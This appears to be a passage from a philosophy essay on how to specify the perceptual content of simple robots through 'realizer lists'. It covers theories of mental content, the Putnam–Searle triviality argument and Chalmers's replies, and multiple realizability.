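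The map does fit a point that *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (Noë, Pessoa and Thompson, 2000) makes about these experiments. The experiments suggest that the visual system doesn't build a detailed internal model of the scene, but it doesn't follow that we fail to perceive the detailed scene. If that's right, a picture of someone's visual content can properly include more than their eyes take in sharply at that moment.

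On Calì's account, the finished picture specifies how perception presents the world to the robot. Chrisley and Parthemore were more cautious and spoke of a hypothetical organism that the robot models. Chrisley's *Synthetic Phenomenology* (2009) draws a general distinction between two senses of the term. It can mean describing the experiences that an artefact has or models, or using an artefact to help describe experiences, whoever has them. Researchers can use an Aibo in the second way without believing that it is conscious. Chrisley and Parthemore gave a practical reason for using a robot, which is that it can look around, generate all the necessary pictures and fit them together.

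Using a hypothetical organism is cautious, but it leaves nothing to compare the picture with. The picture shows what the content would be for an organism with these abilities if the sensorimotor theory were true, and we can only check whether the program follows the theory.

Pictures are also limited in a more basic way, because they have to give a thing a shape even when the machine represents none. The wheeled robot has no camera, but we could still draw what it represents. Gamez mentions work by Holland and Goodman (2003) and Stening and colleagues (2005), who plotted the sensory and motor information stored by Khepera robots, which are also small and wheeled. We could draw our robot as a dot and shade a patch on its left whenever the register holds 1. But the patch would need an outline, and the robot represents nothing about the outline of what is beside it. Someone would then have to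 explain that the patch's shape isn't part of what the robot represents, whereas a list entry can leave shape out.

### Does seeing depend on expecting?

Calì argues that perception is independent of memory and expectation. The main evidence is amodal completion. When a book covers part of a plate, we see a whole plate that continues behind the book, not a plate with a piece missing. The psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa thought this effect helps show where perceiving ends and other kinds of thinking begin. An experimenter can make the completion disappear by altering the pattern and bring it back by undoing the change. Calì stresses that these results hold regardless of what observers know, remember or expect. In one of Kanizsa's figures, a partly covered shape appears among several uncovered octagons. The octagons give us reason to expect another octagon, but we tend to see a different shape.

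Calì raises this objection against a design by Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton, in which a memory module supplements perception with views it has learned to anticipate. But SEER-3 also adds expectations to its current input, so the objection should apply to it.

I don't think it succeeds as it stands, because "expectation" means different things in the two cases. Kanizsa's figures show that completion doesn't follow what the viewer would guess is behind the cover. An expectation in SEER-3 is a stored value for what the camera would register after a certain head movement, not a guess about hidden objects. The visual system could use something similar without relying on the viewer's beliefs.

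The plate is still a problem for SEER-3, but for a different reason. If the robot turns its head towards the hidden part of the plate, the camera registers the book. The map therefore has a book-coloured mark there and nothing to show that the plate continues. A sensorimotor theorist could include other movements, since leaning to one side would reveal more of the plate, but the map would then need more than two dimensions. Kanizsa's evidence also counts against this version of the theory. Suppose you lift the book, find that the plate is broken, and put the book back. You expect to see a broken edge if you lean over, but the plate will probably still look whole. The theorist has to say that your visual system has expectations that differ from yours. Perhaps it does, but we would want evidence for them other than the completion they are supposed to explain.

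Calì's general claim, that perception doesn't depend on expectation, goes too far. In *Expectation-based blindness*, Zivony and Eimer (2022) showed 613 people rapid streams of images at the point where they were looking and asked them to identify the object that a cue picked out. Expectations about the object's category affected whether people became aware of it, even though they were fully attending to it. *Constructing Experience* (2025) discusses the opposite case, in which people perceive something they expect that isn't there.

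Neither result shows that expectation supplies the hidden part of the plate, and some evidence supports Calì. Raftopoulos and Müller, in *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*, argue that the visual system first represents objects from spatial, temporal and featural information retrieved from the scene, before any conceptual information comes in. But this early, nonconceptual processing could still include simple expectations like SEER-3's. So expectation matters to some of what we see, but the kind SEER-3 uses leaves out amodal completion.

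Calì also objects that movement doesn't determine how things appear. Movement is coordinated with changes in the visual field, but what we perceive depends on the order of the field and on what stays constant as it changes. Calì therefore wants to replace the theory behind SEER-3. This would change the map very little. For a robot that stands still and turns only its head, each direction in the visual field corresponds to one pair of head angles, so we could relabel the axes as positions in the field and leave every mark where it is.

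### Referring to a content and evoking it

A realizer list refers to a content, but some specifications evoke the content by reproducing it in the person who receives them. The distinction comes from Chrisley and Parthemore, who apply it to pictures. A thermal camera's image refers to temperatures. We learn from a key that yellow means hot, but looking at the image doesn't make us feel heat. A good photograph of a sunset evokes what it shows by giving us an experience somewhat like seeing the sunset.

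The same picture can specify content or evoke it, depending on how someone uses it. SEER-3's map can be read with a key, as a chart of head angles and expected colours. It can also be looked at as a scene, and then it may evoke something like the content it specifies. A map that is sharp everywhere may do this better than one with blurred outer parts, because your own eyes will take in only part of it at a time. Blurring the outer parts would seem more faithful to the robot's view, which is less sharp there, but if you look directly at the blurred parts, you see blur, and someone who sees a room doesn't normally experience most of it as a blur.

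We can easily overestimate how much we have evoked. Robohub's *Yesterday I looked through the eyes of a robot* describes wearing a headset that showed the view from the cameras of a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot's head and arms followed the writer's, and the illusion was compelling. But the writer had a human experience of the camera images, which the robot's own program might have used only to find a red ball. Calì reports a related point from Chrisley and Parthemore, that having an image of something isn't the same as having an experience of it.

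Of the other methods, self instantiation can evoke a content most directly, as when someone hands over the fruit, although pointing to a brain scan only refers to the content. Ability instantiation refers to the content that the demonstrated system has, but watching the wheeled robot avoid a box doesn't make anyone represent the box as the robot does. Scenarios and Cussins's specifications are descriptions that evoke a content only if the reader can imagine the scene or the action.

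Realizer lists almost never evoke anything. Reading "The left reading is above 200 and the register holds 1" doesn't make something seem close on the reader's left. But because the lists don't rely on evoking content, they can specify it for readers who can't have it, whereas a specification that works by evoking is useless to those readers. Perhaps no reader can have the content of a robot's or a bat's states.

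### Nagel's objective phenomenology

Thomas Nagel wanted descriptions that work for exactly those readers. "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) argues that imagining ourselves with webbed arms and poor eyesight can't tell us what sonar is like for a bat, only what it would be like for us to behave like one. At the end, Nagel calls for an "objective phenomenology" that wouldn't depend on empathy or imagination and would describe experiences, at least in part, to beings who couldn't have them. One might use it to explain seeing to someone blind from birth. Nagel thought comparing red to the sound of a trumpet was of little use for this, but that the structure of perception might be easier to describe, even if something was left out.

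Pictures that evoke a content don't meet this standard, because they work only if the viewer has the right kind of experience. A realizer list might meet it, and so might SEER-3's map if we printed it in braille as a table of angles and colours. If someone understands every entry on a complete realizer list, does she thereby grasp the content?

For the wheeled robot, the answer seems to be yes. She knows which readings lead to which numbers in the register, and she can predict every turn. The robot is so simple that it's hard to think what else there is to grasp.

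A defender can extend this answer to richer systems by appealing to structure. In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell (2025) argues that we can say something about the structure of experience in alien minds and AI, even though such questions seem unanswerable. The psychologist Karl Duncker, whom Calì discusses, had an older version of the idea. If someone wore spectacles that reversed the series from black to white, the series from dark to light would reverse with it. Differences between two people's experiences aren't arbitrary, so other people can study them through the order in which things appear. If contents are largely a matter of such order, a sufficiently good list would let a reader work out that order.

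Some philosophers would go further and deny that anything could be left over. *Can machines have first-person properties?* describes a camp that explains all mental capacities in terms of information processing and normally denies that any aspect of mind is accessible only from the first person. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) examine arguments, such as Daniel Dennett's, that there are no qualia (the felt qualities of experience) because nothing is intrinsic, ineffable, private and immediate. They complain that people rarely justify this inference. If the inference fails, one can believe in qualia without believing that they are impossible to communicate.

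The case that a realizer list can't tell us what an experience is like draws on critics such as Frank Jackson and John Searle. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, even though she could have memorised the complete realizer list for seeing red before she left the room. Gamez makes a similar point about the vocabulary of physics. Saying that a robot represents electromagnetic waves of 590 nanometres doesn't describe its experience of yellow, if it has one, and two robots with the same sensitivity might have different experiences. Gamez still thinks that a precise enough description of a machine that could experience only vertical lines would help us see how much of its experience we can imagine.

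These arguments concern what an experience is like. Content realization has the more modest aim of identifying a content for someone else, and a specification can do that even for a reader who never has the content herself. Similarly, two people may understand every symbol in a musical score, though only one of them can hear the tune in her head. The other still knows which tune it is and could tell it from a different one. In this weaker sense of "grasp", Mary's list doesn't fail just because she has never seen red.

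I doubt that understanding the list is always enough, even in the weaker sense. The reader who understands every entry and can predict the wheeled robot's every turn may still wonder whether it represents a surface on its left or infrared light. She is asking what would make the robot's representation accurate, not what it is like to be the robot. Peacocke's scenarios specify the accuracy conditions directly, but she has to infer them from the list. A defender of lists could reply that for such a simple robot her question has no answer, and that she has grasped all the content there is.

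## What entitles a state to a place on the list

Someone could add "the robot weighs 900 grams" to the small wheeled robot's list, and nothing else on the list would show that this was a mistake. The robot does weigh 900 grams whenever it represents something close on its left. To reject the entry, we need a rule of membership that states what makes something a realizer of a content. Chrisley's definition doesn't include one, because it uses "realize" without explaining it. We also need the rule to check whether a list is sound, since soundness only means that every entry is a realizer.

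The entry "the register holds 1" is a good test case. The robot's weight is obviously irrelevant to what the robot represents, but it is much less obvious why a number in a register should be relevant.

### The realization relation

If a state realizes the possession of a content, a system has the content in virtue of being in that state. The state must last as long as the system has the content, whereas a cause of the content can end sooner. Realization also has a direction, unlike correlation. If the 1 in the register correlates with the content, the content also correlates with the 1, but the robot has the content in virtue of what is in the register, not the other way round.

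Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, considers a psychology whose laws connect computational states to mental ones, so that anything in a certain computational state is thereby in a certain mental state. An entry on an alternative list could be the first half of such a law. Chrisley suspects that identity is too strong a relation to join the two halves, which leaves open what the right relation is.

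Philosophers also say that a circuit realizes a program, so the robot's list involves realization twice. An electric charge realizes the register's holding 1, and that state in turn helps to realize the content. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, declines to define the relation between circuit and program in other terms, because most philosophically interesting concepts, such as cause and knowledge, are hard to define that way. If we also left the relation between a state and a content undefined, two people who disagreed about whether the robot keeps its content when someone switches off its motors would have no criterion to appeal to.

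Theories of mental content are more helpful. They try to explain what determines the content of a mental representation, which Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls the "content question". Shea admits that there is no agreed answer, but each of the main theories can serve as a rule for deciding which states belong on the list.

### Theories of content as rules of membership

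The simplest rule is that a state realizes the content that F if it carries information about F. In a common, loose sense, a state S carries information about F when F is more likely given S, so that P(F | S) > P(F). Suppose that a surface is close to the robot's left sensor 4 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent of the time when the register holds 1. The register's holding 1 then qualifies, but "the left motor is running faster than the right" may qualify too. If there is a surface on the left 80 percent of the time when the left motor runs faster, that motor state carries plenty of information about surfaces, even though the robot also turns that way after hitting a pole.

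A stricter rule would require P(F | S) = 1. This excludes the motor, but it also excludes the register if someone brings an infrared lamp into the room. A state that met this standard could also never misrepresent anything. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, uses the examples of smoke and tree rings, which carry information about fire and the tree's age but don't misrepresent them. Philosophers who want a robust notion of representation usually require it to allow for error.

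Fred Dretske and others allow for error by appealing to functions. On this rule, the register's 1 realizes the content if its function is to indicate that something is close on the left. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating how much fuel there is. Similarly, a 1 that the lamp causes still has the function of indicating that something is close on the left, so it is a mistake. The rule also excludes the motor, whose function is to drive a wheel.

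The register has its function because an engineer put it there for that purpose. So the robot's content depends on the content of the engineer's thoughts, which we would also need to explain. Shea wants to explain how states could have meanings that don't derive from an outside interpreter. Natural selection or learning might supply the function in an animal, but our robot has been through neither.

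A third option is to look at what the state does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that, at least in some cases, a state's causal role captures its content, where having the role means being a variable in a suitable causal model. We can test for this role by intervening on the state. With the left reading at 150 and the right at 60, the program does not change the register. If we write 1 in it, the robot turns right, and if we write 2, it turns left. The motor's speed fits the role less well, because the bump switch changes it too. Neural networks are harder to test in this way. The paper argues that a neuron, or even a set of neurons, does not generally carry a content in these networks, and that an intervention may have to replace a whole function that the network computes.

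But the register's role inside the robot isn't specific to surfaces. If we replaced the infrared sensors with microphones, the register would play the same role between sensors and motors, and the robot would turn away from noise. A defender can extend the role to include whatever normally affects the sensors, but infrared light and surfaces both do, so we still have to choose between them.

On Shea's account, what a state represents depends on what the system achieves. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if there is the right kind of explanation for why it does. That explanation can be natural selection, learning with feedback, a contribution to an organism's survival, or deliberate design. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs its task function.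 Shea calls such a correlation "exploited" when the system makes use of it.

An engineer designed our robot to avoid collisions, and it does so from many starting points. The register's correlation with nearby surfaces explains why turning right prevents a collision. Its correlation with infrared light explains this only because the light usually comes from a surface. So the register's 1 belongs on the list for "something close on the left". This doesn't settle whether such explanations always favour a single content.

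On Shea's account, a system can also exploit a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside. This fits the network that Chrisley and Holland trained on a grid of cells. If the network's operation for "north" turns the location code that goes with one cell into the code that goes with the cell to its north, the codes correspond to the grid as a map does to a town.

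The table compares the rules on three awkward cases. Each cell answers whether the register's 1 would realize "something close on the left".

| Rule | A lamp shines on the left sensor in an empty room | Someone has switched off the motors | An exact copy of the robot comes together by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying information, loosely | yes | yes | yes, in the same sort of room |
| Function of indicating | yes | yes | no |
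| Causal role | yes | no, if the role includes turning | yes |
| Shea's account | yes | yes, if this is a temporary fault | no |

Nobody designed the chance copy, and it has neither evolved nor learned anything, so it has no functions. Yet it has the same states and abilities as the original. If functions matter, a list of the robot's present states and abilities can be sound only for robots with the right history, and whoever writes the list has to restrict it to those robots.

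In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against informational, causal, structural and function-based theories in turn, so they don't have to choose one. The same approach would work for a realizer list wherever the theories agree, but they stop agreeing about the wheeled robot when someone switches off its motors.

### Ramsey's demand

These rules are mostly about what the register represents, assuming it represents something. William Ramsey argued in 2007 that we also have to explain why a state counts as a representation at all. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, takes this to require that a state have content and that the content be relevant to how the system uses the state. An explanation of this use must not exclude mental states we can usefully regard as representations, or be so lax that it implies representations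 are everywhere.

Ramsey thought many scientists were too lax in treating a state as a representation because something in the environment reliably activates it. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but nobody says its function is to represent them. Ramsey called states that only respond reliably in this way "relay switches". *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies the complaint to machine learning, where researchers often define a network's activity as the formation of representations. It quotes Ramsey's remark that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

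*Use and usability* (2026) uses the neutral term "internal states" for states, such as the activity of a network's hidden units, that may or may not qualify as representations. Realizer lists would benefit from similarly neutral descriptions. "The register holds 1" is neutral, while "the obstacle register is on" assumes that the register represents obstacles, which is what we are trying to establish.

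One common test is whether a state can occur without the thing it represents. The register passes, since the lamp can make the program write a 1 when no surface is there. Tyler Burge associates perceptual representation with a more demanding condition, perceptual constancy, which is the capacity to represent a thing as the same while sensory stimulation varies a great deal, as when a ball seems to stay the same size while it rolls away. Our robot responds in the same way to many different readings, but only because it applies a threshold, and it can't correct for the colour of a surface. By Burge's standard, the robot registers information without perceiving anything.

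The register also controls the robot's movements, but on Ward's account its 1 doesn't represent an instruction to get away. Ward argues that a state represents what to do only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex might do this by leading the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers, depending on the object's shape. A state that always produces the same behaviour is a mere trigger, and the 1 always makes the left motor run faster. It would have a better claim to being an instruction if the robot could also back away when its right side was blocked.

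Chrisley and Holland's location codes meet Ramsey's demand better than the register does. The network uses them in place of locations to predict what it would sense after moves it hasn't made, which is much closer to how people use a map. So an author who accepts the demand could keep the location codes and reject the register. But Ward notes that several philosophers find Ramsey's dismissal of detectors too quick. Robert Rupert, for instance, thinks detectors are genuine representations when they belong to a cognitive system. Deciding whether a robot with one byte of memory is a cognitive system is almost as hard as deciding whether its register represents anything.

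### The circularity objection

As Ward reports, Burge concedes that perceptual constancy can't be an independent test for representation, because its definition already uses the notion of representation. Realizer lists face a similar problem:

1. To write a list for a content C, one has to judge whether each candidate entry realizes C.
2. Nobody can judge this without having already identified C.
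3. So the author of the list has identified C by some other means.
4. If those means were good enough, the list isn't needed to identify C. If they weren't, the author's judgements about the entries are unreliable.
5. So a realizer list is never what identifies a content.

The objection fits the wheeled robot's list well, because the list began with the supposition that the robot can represent that there is something close on its left. The entries followed from that sentence, so if it is wrong about the robot's content, the list is wrong too.

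Step 4 leaves out the reader. Specifying a content means identifying it for someone else, and an author can already know which content is meant when the reader doesn't. Someone who recognises a tune can write down the notes for a person who has never heard it. But the objection is most serious for infants, animals and robots, the cases Chrisley wanted the method for, because an author may be unable to identify their contents in advance.

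One reply is that an example can identify the content before anyone writes the list. People could pick out water by pointing at rivers and rain long before they knew its chemical composition. Likewise, we could put a box on the robot's left, say "the content it has now" without stating that content, and then investigate what realizes it.

A single demonstration doesn't distinguish "something close on the left" from "something close", but a second one can. We move the box to the right and specify C as a content that the robot had before and doesn't have now. That excludes "something close", which the robot represents both times, but not "strong infrared light on the left". Further boxes won't help, because they all reflect infrared light. So demonstrations can narrow down the content without the author stating it, but the reply works fully only if they leave one candidate.

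Another reply challenges step 2 by using an independent theory of content. We apply the theory to each of the robot's states in turn and group the states that it assigns the same content. This procedure produces C, so we don't have to start with it.

Shea's theory, however, already specifies the content in a statement such as "there is a surface close on the left". The list only records which states have that content. This record may still be useful, but it doesn't identify C.

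The reply is better if the theory determines only when two states have the *same* content. We can define the direction of a line in this way, by saying that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. We can then sort lines into parallel groups without first identifying any direction, such as north-east. Similarly, we could sort the location codes in Chrisley and Holland's network by their standard for counting two codes as the same, list each group, and refer to "the content that goes with this group". The list would then identify a content that nobody had identified before. Its reader wouldn't learn from the list what makes the content accurate, and the grouping would be only as good as the standard of sameness.

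The theory might also presuppose an interpretation. A commenter on Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* asks how a theorist can select the relevant correlations without already interpreting what a state tracks. Egan answers that theorists start from a capacity they want to explain and then test hypotheses about what the state tracks. The commenter replies that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation. That is true, but it is an interpretation of what the whole animal does. We can observe that our robot rarely hits furniture before we interpret its register, so we can use this fact to interpret the register without circularity.

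### Could a rock have a register?

Even a good rule of membership would be useless if anything could satisfy "the register holds 1". In an appendix to a 1988 book, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system (one exposed to outside influences such as radiation) realizes every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992. *Computation implementation cognition* reports his example that the wall behind him implements the WordStar word processor.

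To apply Putnam's method to our robot, suppose its register holds 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 0 and 0 in seven successive seconds. A rock's exact physical state also changes from moment to moment, and Putnam argues that it never repeats. Call the regions of states that the rock passes through in those seconds *s*₁ to *s*₇. We can then define "the register holds 1" for the rock as "the rock is in *s*₂ or *s*₃", "holds 2" as "in *s*₅", and "holds 0" as "in any of the others". With these definitions, the rock goes through the same sequence as the robot.

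If this is all it takes to have a register that holds 1, the entry covers states of rocks, and a list that relied on it would be unsound. Under different definitions, the rock would hold 2 at the same moment, so it would also satisfy the computational entry for "something close on the right". The same argument works for any object and any computational entry. *Computation implementation cognition* points out that the problem also applies to people, since one brain would implement infinitely many functional organisations, each constituting a different mind.

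Entries about sensors and motors would exclude rocks from a joint list. Putnam accepts that a system needs the right inputs and outputs, but argues that any system which has them realizes every automaton with those inputs and outputs. So any robot that behaved like ours, whatever was inside it, would count as having our robot's register. The computational entry would then add nothing to the entries about sensors and motors. This would be a particular problem for Chrisley, who argued in his thesis that successful specifications must use computational concepts.

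Chrisley replies that computational states have to cause one another in a stronger sense than Putnam uses. Suppose Smith's face twitches just as he drops a stone on a glass. On Putnam's notion of causation, the twitch is related to the breaking of the glass in the same way as the dropping of the stone is. A computational description should also let us predict what will happen next, but we label the rock's states only after they occur. We can't say what the rock's register will hold in the eighth second, because we haven't yet labelled *s*₈.

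Chrisley adds that an interpretation shouldn't be far more complex than the thing it interprets. With a long enough table of definitions, someone could claim that a steel ball was running the expert system Mycin, and could even use the table to answer queries, but the person, not the ball, would be working out the answers.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, requires that the transitions hold in counterfactual cases too. If the system were in a given state, even one that doesn't occur on a particular run, it would have to move to the right next state, however it reached the given one. The rock fails this requirement because slightly different heat or radiation might have sent it into a different state.

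Chalmers then shows that this isn't enough for automata without inputs. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We label each combined state [*i*, *j*], for clock state *i* and dial state *j*. The run with the dial at 1 goes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, and we map these to the automaton's states in order. If this run leaves out an automaton state, we map that state to [1, 2] and use the run with the dial at 2 for the states that follow it. We continue with new dial settings until we have mapped every automaton state. The transitions are reliable, so a clock with a dial meets the counterfactual requirement.

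Adding inputs makes the task harder, but a memory that records every input allows a similar trick. With a dial and such a memory, a device that always outputs zero would implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero whatever the result. Chalmers avoids this by describing a computational state as a combination of parts, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and be able to vary independently.

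Our robot satisfies this condition. We can change the register while keeping the sensor readings the same, and the motors respond as the program specifies. The rock's "register" is a label for the state of the whole rock, so there is no separate part to change. Rescorla reaches a similar result by requiring that a computational model accurately describe the system. In one example, the states of an elevator controller include having the door open on the first floor, and nothing without a door can be in that state.

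Counterfactual conditions have critics, including Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Chalmers discusses a related worry from Tim Maudlin. Suppose our robot makes a run on which the register never holds 2, and beforehand we cut a wire that would carry a signal only if the register held 2. Everything that happens on the run stays the same, but the robot no longer implements the whole program. It would be odd if cutting an idle wire removed a conscious experience. For content, the worry has a simple answer, because the entry for "something close on the left" should include only the transitions that give the 1 its role, and cutting the wire doesn't change those. If we cut a wire that would carry a signal when the register held 1, the robot loses an ability, and it seems much less odd that this could affect what it represents.

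Curtis-Trudel (2024) responds differently in *Computation in Context*, granting that everything may implement every computation but denying that this makes claims about implementation trivial. Once the context supplies a particular way of regarding a system as a computer, whether the system implements a given program is a substantial question. The robot's wiring diagram supplies such a context. On this view, a list with computational entries should come with the diagram readers need to apply them.

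None of these conditions gives the register its content. A register in a pocket calculator can be real and hold 1 without representing anything on the calculator's left.

### Egan's gloss

Egan accepts that the states on such a list are real but thinks it unlikely that any natural relation gives them one determinate content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan calls this realism about vehicles, the states that carry content, combined with pragmatism about content. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) presents the view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism in the psychological sciences.

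Egan distinguishes a mechanism's mathematical content, which comes from the function it computes, from its cognitive content. Our robot's program computes a function from the two sensor readings and the number in the register to the next number in the register. This description would also be true of the robot with microphones. "Something close on the left" is a cognitive content, which we add to show how computing the function helps the robot avoid furniture. Egan calls this addition an intentional gloss. The theory consists of the mechanism, the function it computes and general facts about its normal environment, and these are enough to explain the robot's success.

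Egan illustrates the point with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism has states that vary with shadows. A textbook for both planets could correctly say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows, but readers would find this less helpful than "edge" on Earth or "shadow" on Twin Earth. Similarly, biologists might interpret a frog's state as representing flies, food or small dark moving things, depending on what they want to explain.

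On this view, whether the register's 1 belongs on the list for "something close on the left" depends partly on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to know how the robot avoids furniture will include it. A technician who wants to know why the robot swerves near a heater may put the same state on a list for "strong infrared light on the left". Both lists can be sound for their purposes, so the set of realizers R(C) isn't fixed until we choose a purpose. This also reverses the order of explanation in content realization. Chrisley wanted to use the states to specify which content the robot has, whereas Egan treats the content as a convenient label that helps us follow what the states are doing.

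Critics doubt that content is so easy to separate from the science. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* accepts Egan's test, under which content has a place in scientific explanation only if it is essential to the states and determined by natural relations. But it argues that some research meets this test, such as Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of how cells in monkeys' brains respond to faces. According to the paper, the study distinguishes representational states by their contents, and the way the cells encode faces determines those contents. If so, some entries would belong on a list regardless of anyone's purposes.

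Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that realism about the states is hard to reconcile with pragmatism about their content. The difficulty is easy to miss in the wheeled robot, because a wiring diagram shows where its register is without mentioning what the register represents. A trained network has no component labelled in advance as carrying a given content. Researchers often find such a state by looking for whatever varies with the content they have in mind, so their choice of content influences which state goes on the list.

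## Can a realizer list be complete?

A list can be incomplete even if every item on it is a realizer. On the alternative reading, where each item is enough by itself, a list is incomplete if it omits another realizer, such as the end of the wheeled robot's turn. On the joint reading, where the items realize the content together, a list is incomplete if it omits something the other items need to realize it. For example, a list might include the 1 in the register but omit the connection from the register to the motors.

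Adding an entry fixes a missing realizer, but a missing condition has to be added to an existing entry. A joint list with a missing condition is also unsound by the earlier definition, because its items aren't enough for the robot to have the content.

### Counting the states of one robot

Each of the robot's two sensors gives one of 256 readings, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of readings. The perceptual entry requires a left reading above 200 (55 values) and a right reading below 100 (100 values), so it covers 55 × 100 = 5,500 pairs. The entry doesn't mention the register. If the register can hold any of its 256 values, the robot has 65,536 × 256 = 16,777,216 combined states, and 5,500 × 256 = 1,408,000 of them fit the entry. Listed 50 to a page, those would fill 28,160 pages. A second byte of memory would multiply the number of states that fit by 256 again, even if the program never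 used it.

If the content requires a 1 in the register, most of these states don't belong on the list and we are back to 5,500. The end of the turn, when the left reading is from 100 to 200, adds 101 × 100 = 10,100 states. If we leave aside the ability to turn, which the robot has throughout, one line covers all 15,600 states: "the left reading is at least 100, the right reading is below 100 and the register holds 1".

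That line is a rule, whereas an enumeration names the states one at a time. The rule is shorter and also covers states that nobody has observed. In a year of avoiding furniture, the robot might never have a left reading of 231, a right reading of 17 and a 1 in its register all at once, but the rule includes that state.

If a state has infinitely many realizers, we can't list them all, so we need a rule. Suppose each of a robot's sensors shines its own infrared light and amplifies what comes back, so that its reading depends on the light's brightness *b* times the amplifier's gain *g*. Halving *b* and doubling *g* leaves every reading unchanged. If we ignore noise, all robots with the same value of *b* × *g* get the same readings from the same surfaces. Infinitely many combinations of *b* and *g* give that value, and one equation covers them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple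 Realizability* reviews the work of Ken Aizawa, who calls such cases "compensatory differences" and gives many examples from the sciences.

A rule can also include too many states without its author noticing. Someone might shorten ours to "the program has just run and the register holds 1". The program writes 0 or 2 for 15,500 of the 65,536 pairs. The shorter rule covers the other 50,036, for which the program either writes 1 or leaves the register alone. One of these pairs has a reading of 20 on the left and 150 on the right, which could happen if someone removed a box on the left while putting another down on the right. The robot would then turn towards the second box. Perhaps it still represents, wrongly, that something is close on its left, or perhaps it no longer represents this. Someone who went through the states one by one would have to decide whether to include this case, but the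 shorter rule includes it automatically.

Chrisley's definition calls for states and abilities but doesn't require anyone to name them individually, so I would count a rule as a list if someone could apply it to a machine without first knowing what the machine represents. The line about readings and the register passes this test. The rule "every state in which the robot represents something close on its left" is complete by definition but useless, because nobody can apply it without already knowing which states have the content.

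### Other kinds of machine

A robot with sonar might also represent that something is close on its left, but our rule about infrared readings wouldn't cover that robot. Philosophers call a mental state multiply realizable if physically different states can realize it. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s to attack the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) argues that a defender of the theory must find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The theory covers every other psychological state too, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one does. A defender could still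 define "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state, but Putnam refused to take this seriously.

Content realization can accept that last move, because an alternative list is a series of states joined by "or". The difficulty is whether the series ever ends. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) uses money as an example. People pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques, so a physical description that covered all monetary exchanges would be "wildly disjunctive". Fodor grants that an immortal physicist who waited until the end of history could compile such a description by brute enumeration. But it would cover only the exchanges that had taken place, not all the ones that could have. Fodor thinks psychology is in the same position, since one could build automata with the same psychology out of practically anything.

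The argument shows only that nobody could write down every realizer in physical terms. The set of realizers could still be well defined. Even the limited conclusion requires more than an endless variety of realizers. The molecules of a gas can be arranged in indefinitely many ways at the same temperature, yet "mean molecular kinetic energy" covers them all. Solids, plasmas and a vacuum also have temperatures, which need different physical descriptions. A list would be impossible to finish if there were endlessly many kinds of realizer that differed as gases and solids do, and no physical rule covered them all. Fodor thinks this is very likely for psychology, but accepts that it is an empirical question.

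### Are there fewer realizers than it seems?

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, look at how neuroscientists map brains, whereas Fodor and Putnam relied largely on imagined or little-studied cases. In 1909, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave corresponding areas the same numbers in each. Researchers who want to understand human vision still study macaques. They also get clear results when they average brain scans from many people, though the averages ought to be blurred if everyone's brain worked differently.

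Bechtel and Mundale also explain why multiple realizability looked so plausible. Philosophers described mental states coarsely, so a hungry person and a hungry octopus counted as being in the same state, but they described brain states finely, so no two brains matched. If we describe both kinds of state coarsely, the brains have something in common too. If we describe both finely, the octopus isn't hungry in the way a person is, since it looks for different food and in a different way.

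Polger and Shapiro (2016) wrote the first book on the subject and also doubt that multiple realization is widespread. They count two systems as a case of it only if the systems perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and those differences contribute to what the systems have in common. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't qualify, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. Rewired ferrets don't qualify either. Researchers rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could see, but not as well as other ferrets. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the rewired brain doesn't realize the same visual capacity. They accept some cases as genuine, such as camera eyes and compound eyes.

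Even if Polger and Shapiro are right, a complete list may still be long. It needs every state that is enough for the content, whether or not that state counts as a different *way* of having it. Our robot's 15,600 states all represent a surface in much the same way, but an enumeration has to include each of them. If realizers differ only in such minor respects, though, we have a better chance of finding a rule that covers them.

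The ferrets also show that less specific content generally has a longer list, because more kinds of system can have it. A rewired ferret with blurred vision might fail to tell two similar patterns apart but still see that something is on its left. Its brain would then belong on the list for "something on the left", but not on a list for the fine detail that a normal ferret sees.

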